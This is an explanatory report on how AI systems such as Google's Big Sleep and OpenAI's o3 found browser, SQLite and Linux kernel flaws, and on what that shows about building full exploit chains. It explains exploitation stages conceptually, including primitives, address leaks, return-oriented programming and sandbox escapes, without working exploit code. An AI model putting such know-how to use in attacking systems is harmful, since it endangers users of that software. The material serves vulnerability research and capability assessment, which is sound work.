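# What AI-discovered browser and kernel vulnerabilities show about the ability to build full exploit chains

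## How a software flaw becomes a working attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break the software's security rules. An exploit is a program or an input that uses such a flaw to do something forbidden, most often to run the attacker's own code on another person's computer. Since 2024, AI systems have found previously unknown vulnerabilities in some of the most carefully checked software, including the database library SQLite, the web browsers Chrome and Firefox, and the Linux kernel, which is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and every running program. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate jobs, and a complete attack on a modern browser usually takes several exploits linked together, which security researchers call a full chain. For a while, people mostly had to use the flaws an AI system had found to infer whether it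 could build a full chain. During 2026, AI systems did build working chains, so people can now check those inferences against what the systems built.

The strength of the inferences depends on how much work it takes to turn a flaw into an attack. A single hypothetical flaw can illustrate most of that work.

### The flaw and the input that reaches it

A browser built like Chrome runs each website's pages in a separate process called a renderer, which reads the page, runs its scripts and draws the result. In a hypothetical example, the renderer's code for slideshows contains a flaw. For every slideshow, the code reserves a small block of memory to record where the pictures are and which routine draws the next one. A script on the page may delete the slideshow at any time, and the renderer then releases the block for other uses. The programmer forgot that a script could do this while the renderer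 is halfway through changing pictures. When that happens, the renderer carries on with the change and uses the block after releasing it.

This is a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Use-after-frees and out-of-bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, are both memory-safety flaws. Most browser and kernel code is written in C and C++, which leave programmers to keep track of which memory is still valid, and over millions of lines they make mistakes. V8's developers, who build Chrome's JavaScript engine, reported in 2024 that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 had started with memory corruption in a renderer.

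A person or an AI system could spot the slideshow flaw by reading the source code, but a plausible reading doesn't prove that a flaw exists. SQLite's developers keep a public list of vulnerability reports against their library, and they note that six from 2026 are unreproducible and look like AI hallucinations. The 2025 version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* asked for a demonstration or ordered steps to reproduce the problem, and discouraged reports that consisted mainly of code analysis.

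Next, the attacker must be able to reach the flaw. They control only the web page, so the page must make the renderer run the faulty lines while the picture is changing, in a browser with its normal settings. Some real flaws can't be reached through the input an attacker controls. For example, SQLite had an out-of-bounds error, fixed in 2022, that appeared only when a program passed more than two billion bytes of text through a few specific programming interfaces. Neither a database query nor a corrupt database file could trigger it. To prove that an input reaches a flaw, a researcher runs it in a version of the program that records which lines it executes.

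### A crash, and what a crash is worth

An input can reach the flawed lines without making them misbehave. Even when they do misbehave, the invented browser may well show no sign of it at first, because the released block still holds its old contents and the picture still changes. Researchers therefore test with AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts the program at the first use of released memory and reports where it happened. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test that scores AI systems on each of these stages separately, also uses a stricter check, which requires the input to crash the vulnerable version and leave the repaired version running.

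An input that passes such a check is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real and reachable. Most reports of newly found vulnerabilities stop there, which is reasonable because the developers now have what they need to repair the flaw.

A crash, however, is weak evidence of danger. Most crashes do not indicate vulnerabilities, according to *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. For example, the browser shuts itself down on purpose when it runs out of memory. The absence of a crash doesn't prove that software is safe, either. Many of the worst flaws in JavaScript engines make the engine produce subtly wrong machine code, which causes no crash until an attacker exploits it.

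### Primitives

To exploit the slideshow flaw, the attacker's script tries to put its own data into the released block before the renderer returns to it and treats the contents as a slideshow. If this succeeds, the field that should hold the pictures' location contains an address the attacker chose. The renderer then fetches data from that address, which gives the attacker a way to read memory. If the attacker is lucky, another field in the same block also gives them a way to write to it.

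A limited capability of this kind is called a primitive if it works reliably. Reliability is hard to achieve because the rest of the browser is constantly reserving and releasing memory, and any of that activity can take the freed block before the attacker's data gets there. Testers can show convincingly that a primitive works by hiding a random value somewhere in memory and having the exploit fetch it. They then repeat the test with the memory rearranged, because an input that worked once by accident will fail the second time.

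Many memory errors never give an attacker a primitive. A flaw that SQLite's developers fixed in 2020 let a hostile query overwrite more than two billion bytes of the program's working memory, but only with the character "0" or spaces, and the developers know of no way to use this to take control of the program. Another SQLite flaw, a use-after-free like the invented one, is listed in a public catalogue as letting attackers run code. The developers call that claim misinformation, and as far as anyone knows, the flaw does no harm.

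Google's 2025 rewards for reporting flaws give a rough idea of how much this step was worth. For a flaw in a renderer, a good report that demonstrated memory corruption earned up to $10,000. One that demonstrated a controlled write, meaning writing a chosen value to a chosen address, earned up to $50,000, and one that ran the attacker's code earned up to $55,000. The step from memory corruption to a controlled write therefore accounted for $40,000 of the $45,000 increase in the maximum reward. Rewards reflect what a company wants to buy as well as what is difficult, so they are not a scale of effort.

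### Mitigations and address randomisation

Once the attacker can read and write memory at chosen addresses, they still need to know which addresses to use. Browsers and operating systems have mitigations, which are defences that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. Almost every exploit has to deal with address randomisation, a mitigation in which the operating system puts a program's code and data in different places each time the program starts. An attacker who knows exactly what to overwrite still does not know where it is, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

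To find where things are in memory, attackers usually use an information leak, which makes the program reveal one of its own addresses. From that address they can work out others. The original flaw sometimes supplies the leak, but often it takes a second flaw, which may look trivial in isolation. Chromium rates such leaks as medium severity because they do little harm alone but could help with a memory-corruption exploit.

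The kernel has its own form of the defence, called kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR). LWN's *Kernel address space layout randomization* (2013), published when Linux was adopting KASLR, explained that it moved the kernel's code to a new place each time the machine booted. Programs can stop and start while the machine is running, but the kernel keeps its layout until the next reboot, so a leaked kernel address stays useful to an attacker until then.

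Linux kernel developer Kees Cook distinguishes probabilistic protections from deterministic ones in *Linux Kernel Self-Protection* (2017). Randomisation is probabilistic because it relies on something the attacker does not know, so a leak defeats it. A deterministic protection has no secret to leak. One example is Chrome's MiraclePtr, which is designed to make use-after-frees unexploitable. Chrome applies it outside the renderer, so the slideshow mistake, which was in the renderer, is a vulnerability. Had the same mistake been in the browser's main process, behind a pointer that MiraclePtr protects, Chromium would have filed it as a bug with no security significance.

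To prove that an exploit overcomes the mitigations, testers must run it against the software as users have it, with every defence on, and get the same result after a restart. A demonstration with some defences off is evidence only about the earlier stages.

### Running code, and the two sandboxes

With working primitives and known addresses, the attacker can change which instructions the renderer executes next. In the example, an obvious target is the block's record of which routine draws the next picture. Processors and operating systems generally prevent ordinary data from being executed as code, so exploits often begin by stringing together fragments of code already in the program, a technique called return-oriented programming (ROP). The attacker proves control of the renderer by making it perform an action that was chosen in advance and that no web page could legitimately perform.

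In an early web browser, the attack would have been complete at this point. In Chrome, the attacker is still inside a sandbox, which confines code even after an attacker has taken it over. The renderer has so few rights that it can open almost nothing on the computer. When it needs a file or a network connection, it sends a request to the browser's main process, which either carries it out or refuses after checking it. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that attackers will sometimes run their own code in a renderer and describes defenses meant to protect other sites' cookies and passwords even then. To escape the sandbox, the attacker needs another flaw. It can be in the main process or another privileged process, which has to handle the messages the captured renderer sends, or in the operating system. On Windows, according to Chromium's description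 of the sandbox, there is no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling system services, and a flaw in one of those services can defeat the sandbox.

Chrome has a further sandbox inside the renderer, around the memory of V8, its JavaScript engine. The slideshow flaw avoids this sandbox because slideshow code is not part of V8. Many real attackers cannot avoid it, since 60 per cent of the initial flaws in those Chrome exploits of 2021 to 2023 were in V8. Flaws in V8 are typically compiler errors and rarely plain use-after-frees. For example, the compiler wrongly assumes that some operation cannot change an array, and leaves out a safety check to save time. Writing V8 in a safer programming language would not help, because the compiler itself generates the faulty machine code.

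V8's developers therefore accepted that some such corruption would occur and tried to contain it. They keep JavaScript objects in one reserved region of memory and replace the addresses stored in those objects with distances from the start of the region, or with entry numbers in a protected table. An attacker who corrupts an object can then redirect it only to another spot in the same region. According to the current V8 documentation, this sandbox is meant to stop attackers from corrupting memory outside the region, even if they can change anything inside it and read memory outside it. Getting past the sandbox normally takes an additional flaw.

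One flaw is seldom enough, mainly because each flaw gives an attacker power on only one side of a boundary. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), written for the security company XBOW, describes an AI-assisted Chrome chain from August 2026. A compiler flaw gave control of memory inside V8's region, a flaw in handling animated images gave a single chosen write outside that region, and a flaw in Chrome's crash reporter let the attacker run code outside the renderer's sandbox. The "calc" in the title is the Calculator program. Opening it from a web page is the traditional proof of an escape because a confined renderer has no right to start other programs.

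A single flaw may be enough if it corrupts memory in the main browser process and a web page can trigger it directly. Chromium gives such flaws its highest severity rating. It gives the same rating to a chain of flaws that ends with code running outside the sandbox, although it rates the individual flaws lower.

Linking exploits also adds a difficulty that no single exploit has, because each stage must leave the program stable enough for the next one to run. If three stages each work four times in five, and their failures are independent, the chain works only about half the time. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reported in 2026 a base reward of $500 for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome, compared with up to $250,000 for a full chain.

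### The operating system, from inside and from outside

Code that has escaped both sandboxes usually has the same rights as the person using the browser. It can read that person's files, which is enough for many attackers. Control of the kernel gives access to every account and program on the machine. An attacker can exploit the kernel as the last stage of a chain, or attack it directly from the renderer and escape the sandbox in the process. A chain counts as full whether it ends with the user's rights or with control of the kernel.

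Attackers can target a kernel locally or remotely, and remote attacks are much harder. In a local privilege escalation, the attacker already runs code on the machine with limited rights and uses a kernel flaw to gain more. In a remote kernel attack, the attacker starts with only a network connection.

An attacker who can already run code on the machine can call many kernel functions directly, which puts much more of the kernel within reach. That attacker can also fill kernel memory with chosen data, race two operations against each other repeatedly until the timing is right, or look for a leaked address before attempting the exploit. A remote attacker can reach only the code that handles network traffic, learns only what the machine sends back, and has little influence over what else the kernel is doing. A failed attempt may crash the machine, and the restart moves the kernel to a new address.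 The AI company Anthropic gives examples of both kinds of attack from its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026. The model's local exploits on Linux relied on subtle races and ways around KASLR. Its remote exploit against the file server in the FreeBSD operating system had to split its sequence of code fragments across several network packets.

For flaws of similar quality, a local exploit is weaker evidence of skill than a remote one. But a remote flaw that allows a clean, repeatable memory write may be easier to exploit than a local flaw that depends on winning a very tight race. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* page sets out defenses for a worst case in which a local attacker with no special rights can already read and write all of the kernel's memory, and notes that many of the flaws attackers exploit give them less access. A web page's code running in a renderer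 falls between local and remote. It runs locally, but Chrome's sandbox on Windows blocks its access to a large group of kernel functions.

### Zero-days and n-days

So far the slideshow flaw has been a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Once they learn of it and publish a repair, it becomes an n-day. The repair shows which lines were wrong, and Lee and Brumley point out that it often comes with a test that triggers the flaw. Someone who starts from an n-day therefore has little work to do in the first stages, but the later ones, from the primitive onwards, are as hard as before. This makes n-days convenient for measuring exploitation by itself, but useless for measuring discovery.

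N-day exploits are also dangerous in their own right, because they work as well as zero-day exploits on any machine that hasn't been updated. Chromium aims to get fixes for critical flaws to all Chrome users in under 30 days, and for high-severity flaws in under 60.

### Two meanings of "hardened"

News reports about AI-found flaws often describe the software as hardened, which can mean two different things. Long review and automated testing have removed the easy flaws from heavily tested software, so new flaws are hard to find. In exploitation-hardened software, mitigations and sandboxes make a known flaw hard to use.

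SQLite is one of the most heavily tested pieces of software. Its developers count about 156,000 lines of code in the library and 590 times as many in the tests. The tests exercise every branch of the core code in both directions. The developers also run about 500 million cases a day through a fuzzer, a program that feeds software distorted inputs and checks for failures. Google's separate fuzzing service no longer finds old flaws in SQLite, only occasional ones in new code.

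SQLite's years of testing do little to make a flaw harder to exploit once somebody has found it. SQLite is a library that other programs build into themselves, and it runs with the host program's rights and defences. It offers some protective settings, and one memory flaw repaired in June 2026 was exploitable only where a defensive option was off, but it has no sandbox of its own. SQLite's *Defense Against Dark Arts* advises developers whose programs accept untrusted queries or database files to take their own precautions against flaws that testing has missed. Where Chrome and Safari have let web pages run their own queries, the browser has supplied the sandbox. A new flaw in SQLite is therefore good evidence that its finder can spot what years of testing missed, but very little evidence that the finder can defeat mitigations.

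Simple bugs became rare in V8 before the engine became hard to exploit. Fuzzing and the attention of many researchers had already almost eliminated whole patterns of simple error by the time V8's sandbox became a default, around 2022. Before then, an attacker who corrupted one suitable object could usually read and write the renderer's entire memory. The attacker still had to get past address randomisation and the outer sandbox to complete a full attack, but V8 itself did little to contain the damage. Lee and Brumley now call V8 "exploitation-hardened", and they chose it as their test target for that reason.

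A sandbox can be less thoroughly tested than the code it contains. The 2025 paper *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* describes a tool that tests V8's sandbox by corrupting the data that trusted code reads from inside it. The paper notes that sandboxes of this type had received surprisingly little security testing. When V8's developers opened theirs to bounty hunters in 2024, nearly all the holes then known were simple errors, such as a missing bounds check. Escaping such a sandbox can largely depend on finding one more flaw, so an AI system that is good at finding flaws can help with at least that stage of exploitation.

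## Google's Big Sleep, from SQLite to Chrome, 2024 to 2026

The first AI-discovered flaw that Google published was in SQLite, in 2024. By 2026, Google's AI systems were helping to repair hundreds of flaws in Chrome. Google has described the flaws, often with a severity rating and sometimes with a description of the crash, but it has not published a working exploit for any of the finds described here. The significance of that absence depends on what Google designed the systems to do, and it designed the first one to stop at a crash.

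### Project Naptime

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's vulnerability-hunting team, Project Zero, described a system called Naptime. They tried it on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta in which language models had done badly at finding and exploiting memory flaws. Glazunov and Brand thought the tests were partly to blame. Meta's prompt gave a model the whole source code of a small program and asked for an input that would crash it, with no room for the reasoning and experimentation that human researchers use.

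Naptime put the model inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, code, instructions and checks. The model could look up any function in the target's source code and see where else the program used it. It could run Python scripts to do calculations and build complicated inputs. It could also run the target, compiled with AddressSanitizer, in a debugger and pause at chosen lines to inspect values. When the model reported success, a separate controller checked the result, typically by seeing whether the program had crashed. Each attempt lasted at most 16 steps. Naptime made several independent attempts at each problem because models were bad at pursuing several ideas within one attempt.

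The tools greatly improved the model's scores. In one group of Meta's tests, the model had to overflow a block of memory to make a small program print a score it could not normally print. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, with Meta's original prompt and 20 tries per problem, scored 0.20 out of 1. Inside Naptime, the same model scored 0.71 with one try and 1.00 with ten. A model may therefore fail at exploitation, as at discovery, because of its harness.

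The other group of tests required only a crash, and the results were less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with 20 attempts, but Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the programs halted on any unexpected character, so a model could pass without corrupting memory. When they removed that shortcut, the score fell to 0.55.

Changing a forbidden score is a kind of exploitation, but these small programs had nothing like a browser's sandboxes. Glazunov and Brand also pointed out that the tests left out much of the work of finding bugs. Every program contained a flaw, and the model always reached it through the same kind of input, whereas real researchers spend much of their effort deciding where to look. They thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to a researcher's daily work.

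### The SQLite flaw of October 2024

Naptime soon grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In early October 2024, Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite. Project Zero believed this was the first public example of an AI agent (a model that acts through tools and responds to the results) finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release.

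The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent the programmer's message for a change and the lines altered. They then asked it to look for related problems in the current code. This approach, which security researchers call variant analysis, is based on the idea that where a programmer made one mistake, a similar one may be nearby. Google chose the task partly because attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and partly because a concrete starting point suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search.

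The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to how SQLite plans certain queries. The agent suspected that the new code mishandled query conditions, but it was vague about how. It adapted a test that came with the change, and the test failed to run because it needed an optional component missing from Google's build. The agent then searched the source code for built-in components of the same kind, picked one that generates series of numbers, and wrote queries to exercise it, which crashed SQLite. The agent explained the coding mistake accurately only after the crash, and the flaw was only loosely related to the change it had started from. The researchers said this often happens to people too.

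The bug was a small mistake in one function of SQLite's series component. SQLite identifies a table's columns by number and uses −1 to mark a row's own identifier. The function treated −1 as an ordinary column number, so it wrote to memory before the start of a short list. This is a type of out-of-bounds error called a stack buffer underflow.

The agent's proof of concept did not corrupt any memory, although Google called the flaw exploitable. The agent's build of SQLite contained assertions, which are checks that halt a program when something supposedly impossible happens, and one of them halted SQLite before the bad write. The evidence for exploitability came from the researchers' own tests of a release build, the kind that users run, which omits the assertions. In that build, the write went ahead and damaged part of a stored memory address that the program was about to use. The researchers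 called this "a likely exploitable condition" and noted that the effect would vary with the compiler and its settings.

That was reason enough to fix the flaw quickly, but it was far from giving an attacker an exploit primitive. The number that SQLite wrote was only the position of a condition in the query, so an attacker had little control over its value. Google published a crash and an analysis but no exploit, and it did not show how to make the damaged address point anywhere useful.

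Years of fuzzing had missed this simple flaw, mostly because the fuzzers were not testing the code that contained it. Google's fuzzing service tested SQLite without the series component, and another set-up used an older copy of the function that did not contain the mistake. A third could have reached the flaw, but apparently few people ran it. The team then tried a standard fuzzer called AFL on the right build, with sample inputs that already contained the necessary keywords, and it found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. They conceded that AFL is a poor tool for database queries, since SQLite rejects most randomly altered queries as invalid. They thought a fuzzer written specially for the target would probably have been at least as effective as Big Sleep.

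SQLite's reputation for testing makes this find look a little more impressive than it was. The exhaustive tests apply to the core of the library, and the agent found the flaw in recent code in an add-on that the main fuzzers had skipped. The run is good evidence that an agent could form a rough suspicion about real code, recover from a failed test and produce an input that caused a crash, but much weaker evidence that it could find what SQLite's best testing had missed.

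### A flaw that attackers knew first

In July 2025, *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) reported that Big Sleep had found a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers, in time to stop them from using it. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, believed this was the first time an AI agent had been used to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-6965. When a query referred to a very large number of columns, SQLite stored a position in a field too small to hold it. The number wrapped around to a negative value, which SQLite then used. According to Google's advisory, quoted by Coopersmith (2025) in *SQLite*, test builds halt at an assertion, while ordinary builds read and then write outside the proper block of memory. Google described the cause and the resulting corruption in detail, but again published no exploit.

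Big Sleep found the flaw with help from Google's threat analysts. A Google spokesperson, quoted in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, said the analysts had seen traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not tell what the flaw was. They passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues contained. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, added that a person doing the same work would have had to pore over two versions of the source code. CIRCL, a Luxembourg security centre, keeps a copy of the catalogue record, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), which names the finder as Google analyst Vlad Stolyarov, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

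A hint like this removes some of the hardest parts of discovery. An agent searching without one does not know whether there is anything to find, so it has to judge which suspicious lines deserve more effort and when to give up. Google's team knew that a usable flaw existed. They probably knew which program contained it, and if Joyce's remark describes the real search, they may also have known which changes to compare. A weaker system would have had a better chance under those conditions, so the success is weaker evidence that the agent can find flaws unaided. How much weaker depends on clues Google has not disclosed. Nearly all the searching remained if the clues only named SQLite, but very little remained if they included part of the attackers' query.

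With most newly discovered memory errors, nobody knows whether an attacker could use them. In this case, the attackers' preparations suggest that somebody had found a way to use the flaw, which is stronger evidence that it was exploitable than a reading of the code. But the preparations are evidence of the attackers' skill at exploitation, since Big Sleep's contribution, by Google's account, was to identify the flaw.

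Others were less alarmed than Walker. Google's own advisory rated the flaw High and warned that exploiting it could let an attacker run code remotely. *CVE-2025-6965*, from the Linux distributor Red Hat, rates it Important rather than Critical because an attacker must already be able to submit complex queries. Red Hat knew of no evidence that the flaw had let anyone run code. SQLite's developers, who complain that catalogue entries routinely exaggerate, mention only a read past the end of an array, not the write described in Google's advisory. *CVE-2025-6965*, in the security company Wiz's database, says somebody later published a "proof-of-concept exploit". That phrase can mean anything from a crash to a working attack, and either would be evidence about the flaw rather than about Big Sleep.

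### Twenty reports and a run of Chrome flaws

According to Dataconomy, Google's vice-president of security, Heather Adkins, announced on 4 August 2025 the first 20 vulnerabilities that Google had reported using Big Sleep. They were in open-source programs such as FFmpeg, which handles audio and video, and ImageMagick, which edits images. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* noted that Google was withholding the details until developers had patched the flaws. The public therefore got a list of affected programs, but no crashes, exploits or explanation of what most of the flaws could do.

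A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a statement quoted by Slashdot, that the agent had found and reproduced each of the 20 flaws without human intervention, and that a human expert had reviewed each one before Google reported it. If so, Big Sleep had a proof of concept for every flaw. Luck is a poor explanation for 20 finds, even if it might explain a single one in 2024.

dbugs' *Urban-Warrior*, a page in a vulnerability catalogue, credits a Big Sleep researcher with two ImageMagick flaws, both rated High. In one, calculating an enlarged image's size can cause an overflow and corrupt memory. In *fuzzer and security issues*, an FFmpeg developer, Michael, mentioned fully AI-generated reports from Big Sleep alongside fuzzer findings, and said that the continuous stream of security problems was helping to delay the project's next release.

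Big Sleep was finding flaws in Chrome at the same time. In August 2025 Google credited it with an out-of-bounds write, rated High, in ANGLE, the part of Chrome that handles 3D graphics for web pages, according to a copy of Chrome's release notes kept by FreeBSD. Another ANGLE flaw, a use-after-free, was rated Critical, and Wiz's *CVE-2025-9478* dates its discovery to 11 August. Google (2025) later listed two flaws in V8 in the notes for Chrome 141, an off-by-one error rated Medium and a use-after-free rated Low. A later list, also copied by FreeBSD, credits Big Sleep with two more V8 flaws rated High, one of them a race, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations.

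For each of these flaws, Chrome's release notes briefly state its type, severity rating and report date. Google may restrict the full reports until most users have the fix. The notes include no crash or exploit, and a high rating does not show that an exploit exists, because Chromium rates a flaw largely by what an attacker could gain from it, whether or not the finder has gained it. Big Sleep's two use-after-free flaws received Chrome's highest and lowest ratings, so the type of flaw alone did not determine the rating. Even for the Critical flaw, the catalogue record copied by GCVE (2025) describes it only as one an attacker could "potentially exploit" through a web page.

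The V8 flaws are better evidence of Big Sleep's skill at finding bugs than the first SQLite flaw, because the main fuzzers had covered V8 but not the SQLite code that contained the flaw. However, V8 also has a sandbox to make exploitation harder, and Google did not report that Big Sleep had tried to get past it.

### A harness for the whole of Chrome

In early 2026 Chrome's security team built a new Gemini-based harness to search far more of the browser for vulnerabilities. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the team then made the harness work with other models and built a knowledge base of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and entire code history. They also encouraged developers to write notes explaining which parts of Chrome should trust which, and added a second agent, a "critic", to read those notes. The team runs the search over the same code several times because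 a model can miss on one pass what it finds on another.

One flaw the harness found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. It let a compromised renderer trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer, which Google calls a sandbox escape. An attacker would first need another flaw to take over the renderer. Going by Google's description, the two flaws together would still fall short of a full chain, because they would let the attacker read files but not run programs outside the sandbox.

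Finding this flaw still brings a system closer to an exploit than finding the SQLite flaws did, because an attacker who can trick a trusted process may need little more than the right request, while one who starts from a bad memory write has to build primitives and find addresses. A system that understood the 13-year-old flaw well enough to explain it probably understood most of what an attacker would do at that stage. This is an inference from the type of flaw, since Google described it in one sentence and published neither a demonstration nor an exploit.

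The number of fixes rose steeply over the following months. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, while Asharq Al-Awsat's *We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026) gives a total of 1,036 for the previous 23 versions. Antipov's *Да здравствует ИИ! Google закрыла 1442 уязвимости в Chrome* (2026) put the total for three releases at 1,442. In September, Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) listed another 230 fixes. Several were for Critical graphics flaws credited only to "Google", so it is unclear whether a person, a fuzzer or an AI system found them.

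These totals include bugs from every source, not just those found by AI, and outside researchers were reporting far more than before. By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. AI also speeds up repairs, since language models now draft candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. The tools' effect is clearer in the daily checks that Big Sleep and a companion system called CodeMender run on proposed changes to Chrome. In May 2026, these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users.

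Google published no exploits with any of these figures, and one reason is the design of its harness. Google says its AI analyses source code "strictly at rest", which suggests that the searching agents read Chrome's code without running the browser. A separate system then tries to reproduce the bugs they report. Agents that cannot run their target cannot develop an exploit primitive by trial and error, or check that one stage of a chain leaves the browser stable enough for the next.

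The lack of a published exploit doesn't show that these systems were unable to build one. Naptime's success check usually required only a crash. If Google had built exploits privately, it would have had good reason to keep them from attackers while people were still installing the updates. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that XBOW, an outside company with a different aim, used an OpenAI model to build a Chrome exploit chain, for which Google paid it a record $250,000.

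## The Linux file-sharing flaw found with OpenAI's o3, May 2025

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel that an attacker could reach over a network. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how he sent the model source code and read its answers. Google's Big Sleep could run SQLite and see whether it crashed, but o3 had no tools, so it could not run the code, look up a missing function or test an idea. The find is therefore evidence of how well o3 could read code, and Heelan published enough of his method and results for others to judge how strong that evidence is.

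### Two connections and one login

The flaw was in ksmbd, a file server that runs inside the Linux kernel and uses SMB, the protocol Windows computers use to share files. Linux already had an SMB server, Samba, which runs as an ordinary program. Ksmbd's developers put theirs in the kernel to make it faster, but this means a memory error in ksmbd can damage the kernel directly. In *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday in the Linux SMB*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter asked who used ksmbd in production, and why. Another thought programmers' jobs were safe for a while because o3 had not immediately objected to putting SMB in the kernel.

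When a user logs in, ksmbd creates a session that points to a record about that user. Newer versions of SMB let a client attach a second network connection to the same session, and ksmbd may handle requests from both connections at once, in separate threads. When the client logs off on one connection, ksmbd waits for that connection's unfinished requests but not for those on the other connection. It then frees the user record and clears the session's pointer to it. A request still running on the other connection can keep using the freed record, which makes this a use-after-free.

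The flaw's catalogue number is CVE-2025-37899. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), gives the same cause. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-37899* (2025), a copy of a later version of that entry, lists affected kernels from Linux 5.15 onwards. That release introduced ksmbd in 2021, so the mistake had probably been there from the start.

The flaw is hard to see from the logoff code alone, which checks that a user record exists, releases it, and clears the pointer so that nothing uses the record afterwards. Finding the flaw requires combining facts from different parts of ksmbd. Two connections can share a session, but the logoff code waits for only one of them. Ksmbd counts the requests using a session so that it does not release the session too early, but it keeps no such count for the user record. The reader also has to imagine the two threads taking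 their steps in one particular order. Ordinary tests could run all of this code many times without producing that order. As far as Heelan knew, nobody had publicly discussed a language model finding a flaw of this kind before.

### A test with a flaw that Heelan already knew

Heelan had started looking for flaws in ksmbd by hand, as a break from building tools around language models. When OpenAI released o3, he used the flaws he had found as a quick benchmark.

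Heelan began with CVE-2025-37778, another use-after-free involving the user record. It was in the code that handles logins through Kerberos, a network authentication system. If a session was already valid when a new login request arrived, ksmbd released the old user record. The code seemed to rely on the login then supplying a new record or, if the login failed, on nothing touching the old one, but neither was guaranteed. To find the flaw, a model had to work out how an attacker could get a session into the right state, identify that some paths supplied no new record, and find other code that might use the old one. Heelan reckoned he could explain it all to a colleague in ten minutes.

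Heelan wanted to give o3 the code that an automated bug-finding system might plausibly choose, without picking out the suspicious functions himself. Ksmbd has a separate handler for each command a client can send. He took the handler for setting up a session and added the functions it called, following those calls to a depth of three. He also included the code that receives requests, chooses a handler and closes the connection. This came to about 3,300 lines of code. His knowledge of the known flaw partly shaped the selection, because he chose a depth of three to make sure that o3 had all the code it needed to understand that flaw.

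Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-frees and explained ksmbd's architecture and threat model, meaning what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. In his general instructions, *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, he asked it to trace each suspected flaw from the point where a request enters the code and work out how an attacker would satisfy every condition along the way. He also told it to report nothing rather than a guess. He compared writing these instructions to saying a prayer, and had not tested whether they helped.

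A model can give different answers to the same request, so Heelan ran the request 100 times. In 8 runs, o3 found the Kerberos flaw, and in 66 it reported no flaw. Heelan also counted 28 false positives, or reports of flaws that do not exist. These figures add up to 102, which he does not explain, but the discrepancy barely affects the result. Usually o3 missed the flaw, and its reports were wrong more than three times as often as they were right.

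Heelan gave the same task to two Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan saw a two- to threefold improvement from Sonnet 3.7 to o3, but the counts are too small to confirm that. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as o3's 8 to Sonnet 3.7's 3 about one time in five. A commenter in the Hacker News thread also suspected that Heelan had not let Sonnet 3.7 reason before answering.

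According to a post collected by the security company Intruder, in August 2025 GPT-5 could reliably find the flaw using Slice, a tool that relies on conventional code analysis. By then the flaw was public, so anyone testing the tool knew what it was supposed to find. The claim is evidence that good tools can make a model more consistent, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 could have found the flaw first.

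### Twelve thousand lines

Heelan next gave o3 the handlers for every command at once, along with the code for opening and closing connections, about 12,000 lines in total. If o3 could work with that much code, a bug-finding tool could give it whole files instead of assembling the code for each command.

In another 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos flaw only once, down from eight times. Chance alone would produce a drop that large only about one time in thirty. But one report from the other runs described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, the logoff flaw.

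He did not say how many of the 100 runs had reported it, or how many false positives the 12,000-line test had produced. His only figure for the quality of the reports is a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50. If that means one true report for every 50 false ones, it is far worse than the smaller test's 8 true reports to 28 false ones. The ratio does not show how often a run found the flaw, because a run may produce no report at all, as about two-thirds did in the smaller test. Some retellings have still treated it as a success rate. A Telegram post preserved by CIRCL (2025), for example, claimed that o3 found the new flaw in about one run in 50.

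A ratio of 1 true report to 50 false ones matters most to whoever has to check them. Big Sleep could discard many bad ideas by running the program, but Heelan had to judge o3's reports by reading them. A commenter on Hacker News suggested letting an agent send requests to an unmodified copy of ksmbd until KASAN, the kernel's memory-error detector, reported a problem. That would remove most of the false reports and provide a proof of concept for each true one, which o3's written report did not.

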